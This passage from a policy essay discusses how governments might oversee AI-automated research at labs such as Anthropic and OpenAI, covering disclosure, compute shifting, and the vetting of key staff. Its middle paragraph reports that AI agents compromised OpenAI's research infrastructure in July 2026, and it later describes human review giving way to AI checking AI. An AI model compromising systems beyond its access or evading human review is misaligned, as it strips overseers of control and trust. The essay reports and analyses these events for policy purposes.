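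Those reports would need outside checks. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

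Anthropic now proposes publishing how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that outsiders still depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

A rule can also shift AI labour from some models to others without reducing it much. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it imposed further security restrictions on its most advanced model, Astra. Over the following week, the affected teams used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models, but they used more for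 other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A government might get a similar result if it restricted research with only the most capable models.

### The people who remain

Automation could also make controls on people more practical. If AI takes over routine research, a government may need to watch only the few people who choose the direction of the work and approve the largest experiments. Vetting 50 people carefully is much easier than vetting 5,000, and paying them to stay is cheaper. An exit ban limited to those 50 would frighten fewer young engineers into leaving early.

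A government could make these people legally responsible for what their AI systems do. For example, it could require a named employee to approve every large training run and every increase in the number of AI researchers. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems, so the law would formalise decisions they already make. Investigators would know whom to question, and an employee who could go to prison for a false statement would have a strong reason to check carefully before signing.

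But a signature is of little use if the person signing can't follow the work. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and HotHardware reports that the company now has Claude review every proposed change. A company in a race has good commercial reasons to go further and let AI check AI's work, while a person approves a summary. An official could insist on slower human review, but that would limit the pace of the company's research, and its competitors abroad might not accept the same limit.

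It is also unclear how long these people will remain indispensable. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, also quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation relies on only a few months of data, and the last tasks to automate may well be the hardest. Still, if a government listed the essential researchers today, the list could be out of date before it finished vetting them.
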